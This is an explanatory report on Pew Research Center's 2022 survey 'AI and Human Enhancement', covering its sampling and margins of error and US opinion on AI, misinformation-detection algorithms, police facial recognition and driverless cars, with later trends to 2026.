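# Pew Research Center's 2022 report "AI and Human Enhancement"

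## What Pew asked, whom it asked and how precise the answers are

*AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), by Lee Rainie, Cary Funk and colleagues, reports what US adults thought about six technologies in early November 2021. Three are uses of artificial intelligence (AI), and three are forms of human enhancement, which means raising a person's abilities or health beyond what is usual rather than treating an illness or disability. Pew Research Center, which published the report in March 2022, is a polling organisation that takes no policy positions. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. While drafting the questions, the team consulted nine outside specialists, including the bioethicists Arthur Caplan and S. Matthew Liao and the AI Now Institute's co-founder Meredith Whittaker. The survey ended a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures describe opinion before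 most people had used a chatbot of that kind.

Pew chose six developments that futurists, ethicists and policy advocates were already discussing widely. It also had more specific reasons for choosing some of them. Police reform had been a major topic of debate, especially since the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Most adults used social media, where efforts to curb false information raised worries about free expression. Companies were testing driverless cars on public roads. The enhancements covered thinking, health and physical strength, and Pew had already asked about two of them in a 2016 survey.

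### The six descriptions

Few respondents could be expected to know all of this, so each set of questions opened with a vignette, a description of one technology in one use. In substance the six ran as follows:

- Facial recognition by police: technology that identifies people by scanning their faces in photos, in video or live, and that police could use to look for possible offenders or monitor crowds.
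- Social media algorithms: computer programs that learn to find patterns in large amounts of information, and that social media companies widely use to find false information on their sites.
- Driverless cars: passenger vehicles with software that lets them run with computer assistance and, in the future, with no human driver at all.
- Brain chip implants: computer chips that surgeons would place in the brain, so that people could process information far more quickly and accurately.
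- Gene editing of babies: changes to an embryo's DNA that would greatly reduce the baby's lifetime risk of serious disease.
- Robotic exoskeletons: wearable devices, possibly with an AI system to guide them, that would greatly increase a worker's strength for lifting in manual jobs.

A vignette gives everyone the same thing to judge, but their answers apply only to the use it describes. Someone who rejects a chip for faster thinking might welcome one that restores movement after a spinal injury. None of the six vignettes mentions a price, an error rate or a side effect, and such omissions can change answers substantially. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 experiment in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The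 first reactions to Pew's six technologies are therefore best read as reactions to technologies that work as described.

Pew randomly split the sample in two, asking 5,153 people about the three AI applications and 5,107 about the three enhancements. The order of the three technologies was also random. Because the split was random, both halves represent the same population, and results on driverless cars can fairly be compared with results on brain implants. But no one was asked about both groups of technologies, so readers can't tell from these data whether the people who distrust driverless cars are the same people who distrust implants.

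The topline, Pew's document with the exact wording of every question and the overall results, shows that everyone was asked five questions or sets of questions. One asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned (37% were more concerned, 18% more excited). The others asked whether people can design AI that makes consistently fair decisions, how well AI designers take account of different groups, and what respondents thought of six things AI might do and six ways of changing human abilities. All five came before the vignettes, so respondents had already considered programs that know people's thoughts, and lives decades longer than today's, when they reached the vignettes about police cameras or exoskeletons. If that affected their later answers, shuffling the vignettes would not have removed the effect.

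### The panel

Every respondent belonged to the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of randomly recruited US adults who answer its surveys online. Pew has recruited by address since August 2018, according to *Methodology* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022). It draws households at random from the Postal Service's delivery list, which covers between the low 90s and 98% of the population, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take a survey and then to join, so nobody can volunteer. Pew gives people without internet access at home a tablet and a connection. About a quarter of the active panelists (3,012 of 11,492) had instead joined after random telephone calls between 2014 and 2017.

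Pew invited all 11,492 panelists and counted 10,260 completed interviews, a response rate of 89%, after discarding 19 people whose answers showed signs of carelessness. That rate excludes people who never joined the panel or were no longer active in it. About 12% of the people Pew first approached answered a recruitment survey, 69% of those it then invited to the panel joined, and 42% of those who joined were still active in November 2021. Multiplying the four rates (0.12 × 0.69 × 0.42 × 0.89) gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. This is ordinary for the panel, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports the same rate for a survey of June 2026.

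A low response rate biases the results only if the people who take part differ from the rest in ways that affect their answers. To reduce this bias, Pew weights the responses, counting each respondent as more or less than one person so that the sample matches the adult population in age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, party, religion, internet use, volunteering and voter registration. Weighting can correct imbalances in those traits, but not in traits that Pew did not measure, such as a taste for new gadgets.

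### How much chance could have moved the figures

The margin of sampling error is how far a survey percentage may be from the true figure, at 95% confidence, because of chance in drawing the sample. If Pew ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. For a simple random sample, in which every answer counts equally, the margin is widest for a result of 50%, where it equals 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), with n the number of respondents. For 10,260 respondents, it is 0.97 percentage points.

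Pew's published margin of error is 1.6 points, compared with 0.97 for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference comes from weighting. When some answers count several times as much as others, the total depends more heavily on a few people. The design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance, is (1.6 / 0.97)², or about 2.7, so Pew's 10,260 respondents are about as informative as a simple random sample of 3,750. Applying the same factor to a half-sample of 5,107 people gives a margin of 2.3 points, which matches Pew's table of margins. This larger margin applies to all the questions about the six technologies.

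Now take a result that looks close. Asked about the widespread use of algorithms by social media companies to find false information, 38% called it a good idea for society and 31% a bad idea. Could chance have produced that lead of 7 points? Comparing it with 2.3 will not settle the matter, because both percentages are uncertain and they tend to err in opposite directions: a sample with too many enthusiasts probably has too few critics. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the margin for the gap itself in a simple random sample:

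1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

With p₁ = 0.38, p₂ = 0.31 and n = 5,153, the margin of error on the lead is 2.26 points before weighting. Weighting again widens it by a factor of about 1.65, the square root of the design effect, to 3.7 points. The 7-point lead is nearly twice that, so sampling chance is a poor explanation for it, and the true lead plausibly lies between about 3 and 11 points. The calculation is approximate because the design effect varies from question to question. An exact one requires the individual answers and weights, which anyone with a Pew account can download from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99*.

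Smaller groups have wider margins of error, some much wider. In the table, Republicans and Democrats include independents who lean towards each party, and religious commitment is Pew's index of how important religion is to a person and how often they attend services and pray. The White, Black and Asian groups exclude Hispanic adults.

| Group | Respondents | Margin, full sample | Margin, half sample |
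|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 10,260 | ±1.6 | ±2.3 |
| Men | 4,549 | ±2.5 | ±3.6 |
| Women | 5,628 | ±2.0 | ±2.9 |
| White | 7,163 | ±1.8 | ±2.6 |
| Black | 809 | ±5.1 | ±7.2 |
| Hispanic | 1,458 | ±5.0 | ±7.1 |
| Asian | 356 | ±8.0 | not given |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 895 | ±5.0 | ±7.2 |
| Ages 65 and over | 3,048 | ±2.6 | ±3.7 |
| Republicans | 4,869 | ±2.3 | ±3.3 |
| Democrats | 5,142 | ±2.2 | ±3.2 |
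| High religious commitment | 2,158 | ±3.2 | ±4.6 |
| Low religious commitment | 2,472 | ±3.3 | ±4.7 |

The margin of error for a gap between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Within one half of the sample, a gap between Republicans and Democrats needs to exceed roughly 4.6 points, and one between Black and White adults roughly 7.7. The 356 Asian respondents were all English speakers and may not represent Asian Americans as a whole. Pew gives no separate results for Asian adults on any of the six technologies because each half of the sample included too few of them.

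Sampling chance is only one source of error, and probably not the largest. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research and later one of the methodologists who advised on the 2022 report, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). In June and July 2021, Pew put factual questions to three randomly recruited panels, including its own, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records. According to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, the three panels' results differed from the benchmarks by 2.6 points on average, compared with 5.8 for samples of online volunteers. Each panel supplied about 5,000 people, close to the size of one random half of the 2022 sample. With a margin of 2.3 points, chance alone would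 produce an average difference of about 1 point, so most of the error came from other sources.

All three panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, even after weighting for voter registration and volunteering. People who join survey panels are unusually engaged in politics and civic life, and they may well hold firmer views on government regulation than other people do. By 2026 Pew was also weighting the panel to turnout and vote choice in the 2024 election, but the 2021 figures lack that correction.

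### The recurring questions

Four kinds of question return from one technology to the next, and each has its own blind spots.

For all six technologies, Pew asked whether widespread use would be (for social media algorithms, "has been") a good or bad idea for society, and respondents could also answer "not sure". The answers show the balance of opinion on widespread use, but not how strongly people feel or whether they would use the technology themselves. Between 27% (police facial recognition) and 42% (exoskeletons) of respondents answered "not sure", a group that mixes people who know nothing about a technology with people who know a good deal about it and are torn. The general question on AI in daily life gave torn respondents a separate option, "equally concerned and excited", which 45% chose.

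The order of the answers may also have affected the result. The topline marks a random order of answers for many questions but not for this one, so "good idea" presumably always came first. Pew Research Center notes that people who fill in a survey themselves tend to favour answers at the top of a list. If the order moved 2 people in 100 from "bad" to "good", it would account for 4 of the 7 points by which "good" led "bad" for social media algorithms.

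Pew asked whether four technologies it regarded as still in development (driverless cars, implants, gene editing and exoskeletons) should be tested under existing standards or a higher one. Between 72% and 87% chose the higher standard, depending on the technology. But Pew did not describe the existing standards, and no version of the question mentioned the delay or expense that higher standards might bring. The result is good evidence that people want caution, but weak evidence that they find current rules inadequate, since many cannot have known what those rules were.

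Pew asked all respondents, for each technology in their half of the survey, which concerned them more as its use becomes widespread: that government will go too far in regulating it, or not far enough. The question had no option for people who worried about neither, worried about both equally, or had no opinion. The standards question had the same form, and only 1% to 3% left either question blank. For exoskeletons, 42% were not sure whether they would be good or bad for society, yet 97% named a greater concern about regulating them, so at least 39% did both. Many of these answers must be leanings that the format prompted people to state. They are still useful for comparing groups, because Republicans and Democrats chose between the same two options, but a national split of 51% to 47% should carry little weight. The margin of error for the gap between two answers on a question like this is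 about 4.5 points, and the gap is within that margin for four of the six technologies.

Finally, for every technology except social media algorithms, Pew asked about mitigating conditions, 14 in all. Respondents judged whether each rule or design feature would make the technology more acceptable, less acceptable or neither. Their answers can be used to rank the safeguards, but not to tell how many people each would win over, because something can become more acceptable and still be unacceptable. For example, 56% called brain implants a bad idea, and 59% said implants would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. At least 15% must have given both answers, and Pew did not ask whether implants with such a switch would still be a bad idea. "No difference" is also ambiguous, because it could come from people who already found implants acceptable or from people who would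 refuse one on any terms.

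## AI in general and algorithms that look for false information

Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 45% of respondents said they were equally concerned and excited, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was higher among Republicans than Democrats (45% against 31%) and among people without a bachelor's degree than graduates (40% against 32%). It also rose with age, from 31% of adults under 30 to 43% of those aged 65 and over.

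People who were more concerned than excited about AI, or more excited than concerned, gave their main reason in their own words, and Rainie and colleagues sorted the answers into categories. Among the concerned, 19% wrote about job losses, 16% about surveillance, hacking or digital privacy, and 12% about losing human connection or human qualities. Another 8% feared that AI would become too powerful, and 8% feared that people would misuse it. Among the excited, 31% expected AI to make life and society better, 13% mentioned saving time, and 10% saw it as inevitable progress.

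These are shares of fairly small groups, so 19% of the concerned is about 7% of all adults. A low figure also doesn't mean that few people have a worry, because people asked for a main reason usually write down one thing, and a fifth of the concerned wrote nothing. For example, only 2% of the concerned mentioned human bias in AI, but when Pew asked about the subject directly, about a third of all adults said that AI designers do not take good account of Black or Hispanic people. Pew did not ask the 45% who felt equally excited and concerned to explain why.

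Feelings about AI depended heavily on what it would do. AI that could do household chores would excite 57% of adults, and AI that could perform repetitive tasks at work would excite 46%. Opinion was nearly even on AI that could diagnose medical problems (40% excited, 35% concerned) and negative on AI that could handle customer service calls (27% excited, 47% concerned). Two other uses were AI that could know people's thoughts and behaviours and AI that could make important life decisions for people. In each case, just 9% would be excited and about three-quarters would be concerned.

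Control over one's own life explains this ranking better than how technically ambitious each use was, because in 2021 a machine that could do the housework was further off than one that could answer routine calls. The wording also contributed, as "make important life decisions for people" describes a loss of control, while "perform household chores" describes only a benefit. Personal stakes probably mattered too, since 36% of people with a high school education or less were concerned about AI doing repetitive work, compared with 12% of those with postgraduate degrees.

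### Fair decisions and whose experience counts

Pew also asked whether people can design AI that consistently makes fair decisions in complex situations, and 30% said yes, 28% said no and 41% were not sure. The margin of error for the difference between yes and no is about 2.4 points, so the two groups were statistically tied. Men were more optimistic than women (38% against 22%), and women were more often unsure. Pew did not define "fair", and people who said no could either distrust AI in particular or think that no human or machine is consistently fair in complex situations.

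About half of adults said that AI designers take the experiences and views of men (51%) and White adults (48%) into account very or somewhat well. The figure was about 36% for women, 33% for Asian adults, 25% for Black adults and 23% for Hispanic adults. Among Black adults, 47% said that designers do not consider Black people's experiences and views well, compared with 29% of White adults. White adults were the most likely to be unsure, even about their own group. Forty-five percent could not say how well designers consider White people, compared with 30% of Black adults and 21% of Asian adults.

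Few respondents are likely to have seen an AI design team at work, so their answers are better evidence of whom they expect technology companies to listen to than of what the companies do.

### The same question from 2021 to 2026

Pew has put the question on excitement and concern to its panel six times. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results up to June 2026:

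| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021 the question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. In later surveys it was about "artificial intelligence (AI)", according to the June 2026 topline from Pew Research Center (2026). The new wording may explain some of the drop in excitement between 2021 and 2022, but not the much larger change after that.

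OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve days before the second survey began. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reported concern at 38% in that survey, little changed from the year before, so the release had no visible effect on national opinion in its first weeks. Eight months later concern was 14 points higher. With about 11,000 people in each survey, that rise is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

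ChatGPT may have caused the rise in concern, since chatbots became widely known between the two surveys. But the same months brought GPT-4, rival chatbots and much-reported warnings from AI researchers, and there was no comparison group of Americans who had heard about none of this. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* helps rule out one explanation, that more people had merely become aware of AI. The share who had heard a lot about it rose from 26% to 33%, but concern grew both among people who had heard a lot (from 31% to 47%) and among those who had heard a little (from 39% to 58%). Those who had heard a lot were the less worried group in both surveys, so an increase in their number would not by itself have raised the national figure. Therefore, what people were hearing, or how they interpreted it, must have changed.

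The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), but overall concern about AI barely changed. If using a chatbot reliably either alarmed or reassured people, an increase this large should have changed overall concern, unless the two effects cancelled out. Familiarity has not made the public hopeful, either. In the February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults behind these figures, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one.

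Although the total has stayed steady, concern has shifted in opposite directions among age groups. It rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The party gap of 2021 has closed. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to a Pew text reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Job losses were the most common worry in written answers in 2021, and most adults now expect them. McClain and Park report that in June 2026, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

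### Algorithms that look for false information

Social media companies were already using algorithms to find false information in 2021. Among social media users, 74% had seen a post labeled or flagged as false. Opinion on whether widespread use of the algorithms was good for society split along party lines and varied with how much people had heard about the subject. The last column of the table leaves out those who were unsure.

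| Group | Good idea | Bad idea | Not sure | "Bad" among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 31% | 30% | 45% |
| Republicans | 22% | 49% | 29% | 69% |
| Democrats | 53% | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| Heard a lot | 40% | 47% | 12% | 54% |
| Heard a little | 43% | 30% | 27% | 41% |
| Heard nothing | 26% | 18% | 55% | 41% |

People who had heard a lot about the algorithms were far less likely to be unsure about them than people who had heard nothing, and far more likely to be negative (47% against 18%). Much of the gap in negative views exists because more of them had formed an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the negative share was the same for those who had heard nothing and those who had heard a little, and higher only for those who had heard a lot. This doesn't establish that learning about the algorithms turns people against them, because someone angry about a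 deleted post has good reason to read up on the subject, and people who followed it closely in 2021 may have differed in politics from those who did not. By contrast, people with more formal education were more favorable, with half of those with postgraduate degrees calling the algorithms a good idea, compared with about a third of those with a high school education or less.

Most people thought the algorithms were doing harm. Seven in ten said their use was definitely or probably leading to the censorship of political viewpoints, and 69% said it was leading to the wrongful removal of news and information. Only 40% thought it was making trustworthy information easier to find, and 35% thought it was allowing more meaningful conversations. But these questions had no "not sure" option. Six in ten of those who had heard nothing at all about the algorithms still said wrongful removals were happening,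 so many of them must have been guessing, perhaps from a general distrust of the companies. The answers also don't show the scale of the harm people had in mind, since someone could say yes while thinking of a handful of mistakes or of the systematic suppression of one party.

86% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought political censorship was occurring. The gap was about as wide on whether trustworthy information was becoming easier to find, which 52% of Democrats but only 26% of Republicans believed. Companies had recently put fact-check labels on false claims about the 2020 presidential election and the coronavirus, which probably widened the partisan gap because the parties were already bitterly divided on both subjects.

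#### How the companies should decide

A majority (57%) wanted people and computer programs to decide together what is false, while 21% wanted mostly people to decide and 6% mostly programs. Only 22% said programs were worse than humans at finding false information, while 19% said they were better, 25% said about the same, and 32% did not know. Many people therefore seem to have wanted a human involved whether or not it improved the results.

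Respondents also had to choose between speed and accuracy. 69% put accurate decisions first, even if some false information stays up for longer, and 28% put quick decisions first, even if some accurate information disappears by mistake. Because each option included a drawback, the result is more informative than that of a question about accuracy alone, which almost everyone would favour. Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to choose speed (38% against 18%), and Black adults were more likely than White adults (41% against 24%).

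Most adults (72%) had little or no confidence that social media companies would use the algorithms appropriately, including 63% of Democrats. Since 53% of Democrats also called the algorithms a good idea, at least 16% of Democrats must have approved of the practice while distrusting the companies. Despite the widespread distrust, 51% of adults wanted the companies to have a major role in setting standards, more than chose social media users (46%) or federal agencies (40%).

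On regulating algorithms that look for false information, 53% of respondents worried more that government would not go far enough and 44% that it would go too far. The 9-point gap is twice the margin of error for such a comparison, so the lead is real, but it is less clear what kind of regulation people wanted. Regulation could mean forcing companies to take down more false posts or forbidding them to take down political opinions, so the 63% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans who answered "not far enough" may have had opposite laws in mind.

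### Algorithms that make final decisions about people

The same half of the sample considered whether similar programs should make final decisions outside social media. Majorities were opposed in all four cases:

| Final decision | Oppose | Favour | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patients get a medical treatment | 70% | 12% | 17% |
| Who is a good candidate for parole | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Which job applicants go on to the next interviews | 60% | 18% | 21% |
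| Whose mortgage to approve | 56% | 21% | 22% |

This opposition matches the alarm about AI that makes life decisions, but the wording probably increased it. Pew asked about the programs at the end of a set of questions about censorship and wrongful removals, and described them as being like those that social media companies use to find false information. It also asked only about final decisions, so the figures are poor evidence of what people think of advisory systems, such as a program whose advice a doctor can overrule.

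Black and Hispanic adults were somewhat more likely than White adults to favour algorithmic decisions on medical treatment, parole and job interviews, although support was low in every group. This seems inconsistent with the doubts that many Black adults had about AI designers. Pew did not ask for reasons, but some may have expected the algorithms to discriminate less than the people they would replace, as advocates of such systems argue they can.

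### Changes on the platforms since the survey

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end its outside fact-checking programme, starting in the US. Notes written by users, modelled on those of Elon Musk's platform X, would replace it, according to Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). Under the old programme, Meta picked out possible misinformation from signals such as how fast a post was spreading, and the fact-checkers assessed it. PolitiFact, a partner in the programme, pointed out that Meta, not the fact-checkers, decided whether to remove posts. Meta also exempted politicians' speech from checking. Meta began accepting users' notes in March 2025, and Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* reported that work on the feature had barely started when the company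 announced it.

Most respondents to the 2021 survey wanted people involved in deciding what is false, but Pew did not ask whether those people should be professional fact-checkers or other users. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what Americans think of Meta's current system.

In February and March 2025, a few weeks after Meta's announcement, Pew asked a broader question about restricting false information online, even if that limited freedom of information. *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content* reports that 60% wanted technology companies to restrict it, down from 65% in 2023, and 51% wanted the government to do so, down from 55%. Democrats accounted for most of the decline. Their support for government restrictions fell from 70% to 58%, while Republican support rose from 39% to 43%. President Trump had returned to office in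 January, and Democrats' support was higher under Joe Biden than it has been under Trump, so some of them evidently answered with the current administration in mind.

More recent polls have dealt with social media companies rather than their algorithms. Three in five Americans favoured stronger oversight of them in an August 2026 poll covered by Lange and Rozen (2026) in *3 in 5 Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies*. In November, St. Aubin (2026) reported in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* that about seven in ten think these companies have too much political power. Republicans and Democrats largely agree on that, as the local news site Fingerlakes1.com noted in *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026). Only 37% of adults told AP-NORC (2026) that it is easy to know whether information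 is true, about the same as in 2024, so the problem that the algorithms were supposed to ease remains.

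## Facial recognition by police and driverless cars

The 5,153 people who answered Pew's questions on social media algorithms also answered questions about driverless cars and facial recognition by police. Facial recognition had the most support of all six technologies. 46% called its widespread use by police a good idea for society, 27% called it a bad idea, and 27% were not sure. For driverless cars, 26% said they were a good idea, 44% said they were a bad idea, and 29% were not sure.

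### Support for facial recognition despite doubts about the police

Most people expected facial recognition to help the police, but most also expected the police to use it in troubling ways:

| If use becomes widespread, police would... | Would happen | Would not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Find more missing persons | 78% | 20% |
| Solve crimes more quickly and efficiently | 74% | 25% |
| Be able to track everyone's location at all times | 69% | 29% |
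| Monitor Black and Hispanic neighborhoods much more often than others | 66% | 32% |
| Make more false arrests | 53% | 45% |
| Be better able to keep crowds under control | 49% | 50% |

These questions had no "not sure" option. Most people who expected tracking or unequal monitoring said it would "probably" happen, and about a quarter of all respondents said each would "definitely" happen.

The figures imply that some people supported police use of facial recognition while expecting harm from it. At least 15% of adults must have called it a good idea while expecting police to be able to track everyone, and at least 12% while expecting heavier monitoring of Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. The overlap could be much larger in both cases. Some supporters may not have minded being watched. When Pew asked respondents to choose between two statements, 60% said people should assume they are being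 monitored in public, and 39% said people should have a right to privacy there. Supporters of police facial recognition chose the first statement more often than opponents did (71% against 46%). But "should assume" is ambiguous, since a person who hates surveillance could still think it wise to expect it.

The report found that 33% of adults thought crime would fall if police used facial recognition widely, while 57% thought it would stay about the same and 8% thought it would rise. Since 46% called the technology a good idea, at least 13% did so without expecting crime to fall. These views are consistent, because police could find a missing child or identify a robber sooner without changing the national crime rate.

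When asked whether a facial recognition match should be good enough evidence for an arrest, even if there was a small chance the program was wrong, 70% of respondents said no and 27% said yes. Even among people who called the technology a good idea, only 40% said yes. Most supporters seem to have pictured a tool that produces leads for officers to check. The reference to a possible error probably made some people more cautious, since Pew's opening description of the technology had not mentioned errors.

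### Differences by age and race

Age divided opinion on police facial recognition more than race or party did. Among adults aged 65 and over, 54% called it a good idea and 16% a bad one. Among adults under 30, 35% said good and 42% said bad, although that 7-point gap is well within the margin of error for a group that small. Among people with a high school education or less, 52% called it a good idea, compared with 40% of people whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Republicans (48%) and Democrats (43%) were only 5 points apart, compared with 31 points on social media algorithms.

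On the same question, 40% of Black adults said good idea, compared with 47% of White adults and 48% of Hispanic adults. The 7-point gap between Black and White adults is small enough for sampling chance to explain. Much wider gaps appeared when Pew asked what the police would do:

| Share who said | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police would definitely monitor Black and Hispanic neighborhoods much more often | 18% | 48% | 37% |
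| Police would definitely make more false arrests | 11% | 28% | 19% |
| Policing would become more fair | 36% | 22% | 40% |
| Policing would become less fair | 23% | 29% | 25% |

In July 2022 Pew returned to these answers in a separate analysis, *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police*. Black adults were split on the technology, with 30% calling it a bad idea and 30% unsure. Nearly half (47%) thought it would not change how fair policing is. That answer isn't necessarily reassuring, because someone who already thinks policing is unfair could expect it to stay just as unfair.

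An earlier survey suggests that Black adults' doubts had more to do with the police than with the technology. In June 2019, Pew asked 4,272 adults whom they trusted to use facial recognition responsibly (Smith 2019, *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*). Of these, 56% trusted law enforcement agencies, 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers. Black adults were less likely than White adults to trust law enforcement with it (43% against 61%), but they were also less likely to distrust technology companies with it (34% against 55%).

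In that 2019 survey, 59% accepted police use of facial recognition to look for security threats in public places, and 15% found it unacceptable. The 59% is not directly comparable with the 46% from 2021, because Pew asked in 2019 whether use for a stated protective purpose was acceptable, and in 2021 whether widespread use would be good for society. The age pattern was already present in 2019, when acceptance ranged from 42% of adults under 30 to 76% of those 65 and over.

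### Where police may scan faces, and under what rules

The 2021 questions about particular places are closer to the 2019 wording, and their results are closer to the 2019 results. Among adults, 63% accepted scanning people as they enter large events such as concerts, 61% accepted scanning people at public protests, and 31% accepted scanning people as they walk down the street. At least 30% of adults therefore accepted scanning at protests but not on the street. One plausible reason is that a crowd presents a specific security risk and people can choose whether to join it, whereas scanning on the street would cover everyone's daily life.

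Pew Research Center found similar acceptance of scanning at protests among White (63%), Black (60%) and Hispanic adults (57%). These groups may have been picturing different protests in November 2021, such as the marches after George Floyd's death or the attack on the US Capitol that January. Black adults were less accepting of the other two uses than the public as a whole, with 52% accepting scans at large events and 26% on the street.

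Pew tested three mitigating conditions:

| Condition | More acceptable | No difference | Less acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers first receive training in how the systems can misidentify people | 64% | 23% | 11% |
| Police notify people of the events and spaces they scan | 53% | 28% | 18% |
| People without criminal records can opt out of the databases | 45% | 28% | 26% |

Black adults were the least likely to say that any of the three measures would make police use of facial recognition more acceptable. Thirty-five percent said this about the opt-out, compared with 45% of White adults and 47% of Hispanic adults. Training officers to recognise errors would do little to reassure someone who worries about where police point the cameras.

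The right to opt out would have mattered to many people. Rainie and colleagues cite a 2016 Georgetown Law study, which found that police facial recognition databases already held the faces of half of American adults, some of them from driver's licence photos. Smith noted in 2019 that agencies were searching motor vehicle records to identify people without their consent, including people with no criminal record. Federal law enforcement agencies were also using the technology by the time of the 2021 survey, though nobody had a complete count of the police forces that used it. It is unclear why a quarter of respondents disliked the opt-out, but some may have thought it would make the searches much less useful.

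When asked about regulating police use of facial recognition, 51% worried more that government would not go far enough and 47% that it would go too far, a difference that could be due to chance. Most Democrats (62%) worried more about too little regulation, and most Republicans (59%) about too much. Such regulation would restrict the police, so the Republican answer may reflect support for the police as well as distrust of government. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to want police departments to have a major role in setting the standards (56% against 45%), and much less likely to want federal agencies to have one (35% against 61%).

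Outside policing, people again preferred uses tied to security. About half favoured using facial recognition to confirm a cardholder's identity in shops (53%) and to track who enters or leaves apartment buildings (51%). Only 30% favoured employers using it to track attendance, and 19% favoured social media sites using it to identify people in photos automatically.

### Why driverless cars met more resistance

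Most respondents (63%) said they would not want to ride in a driverless car, while 37% said they would. Their answers closely matched their views of the cars' effect on society. Of those who called the cars a good idea, 86% wanted to ride in one, and of those who called them a bad idea, 89% did not. By subtraction, roughly a third of those who were unsure about the effect on society wanted to ride in one.

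Among men under 50, 59% wanted to ride in a driverless car, compared with about a third or less of women under 50, men aged 50 and over, and women aged 50 and over. Overall, 45% of people said they would not be comfortable sharing the road with driverless cars, while 21% said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

Safety is the main argument for driverless cars. In the survey, 39% of adults thought widespread use would reduce the number of people killed or injured in traffic accidents, 27% thought it would increase the number, and 31% expected little difference. Only 26% called the cars a good idea, so at least 13% expected fewer deaths and injuries but still did not endorse the cars.

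In the survey, 83% of respondents expected driverless cars to put many people who drive for a living out of work, and 76% thought hackers could easily break into the cars' computers and endanger people. Almost half (46%) expected the gap between richer and poorer Americans to widen, while 8% expected it to narrow. But 72% thought older and disabled people would be able to live more independently, and 56% thought travel would be less stressful.

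People can think a harm is likely without rejecting a technology because of it. Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* reports a 2017 survey that asked people who would not ride in a driverless vehicle to explain why in their own words. 42% wrote that they did not trust the technology or did not want to give up control to a machine in a life-or-death situation, and another 30% mentioned safety. Only 2% mentioned hacking. So the 76% who said hacking was likely when Pew raised it in 2021 probably include many people who had other reasons for not riding in a driverless car.

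Opinion was otherwise broadly similar in 2017, when 56% would not have wanted to ride in a driverless car, 39% expected fewer deaths and injuries, and 30% expected more. Pew changed the wording between the two surveys, so the rise from 56% to 63% in the share unwilling to ride may not be a real change.

#### Whom the car should protect

Pew also asked respondents about a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which the driver of a runaway trolley can save several people by switching to a track where it will kill one. Pew's version asked whose safety a driverless car's computer should put first in an unavoidable accident. Of the respondents, 40% chose the passengers, 18% chose people outside the car, and 41% were not sure.

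The question didn't specify how many people were at risk, which is what makes the original dilemma hard. Someone might put one passenger ahead of one pedestrian but not ahead of five, or put passengers first only when picturing themselves in the car. The result would be a poor basis for programming a car, though it does show which way people leaned and how many had no settled view.

#### Rules for the cars and the kinds of vehicle

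Nearly nine in ten (87%) wanted driverless cars to meet a higher testing standard than regular cars, the largest share for any of the four technologies on which Pew asked this, though respondents did not learn what the existing standard was. Majorities also said that each of four conditions would make the cars more acceptable:

| Condition | More acceptable | No difference | Less acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
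| Regular reports on accidents the cars cause | 71% | 18% | 10% |
| Labels identifying the cars as driverless | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| Dedicated lanes | 67% | 22% | 10% |
| Someone in the car with a driver's licence | 57% | 33% | 9% |

Labelling driverless cars costs little, while dedicated lanes would require cities to build new roads or take space from other traffic. Pew mentioned neither cost. In 2017, when it asked directly about requirements, 83% of respondents favoured dedicated lanes and 87% favoured having a person in the driver's seat who could take over in an emergency.

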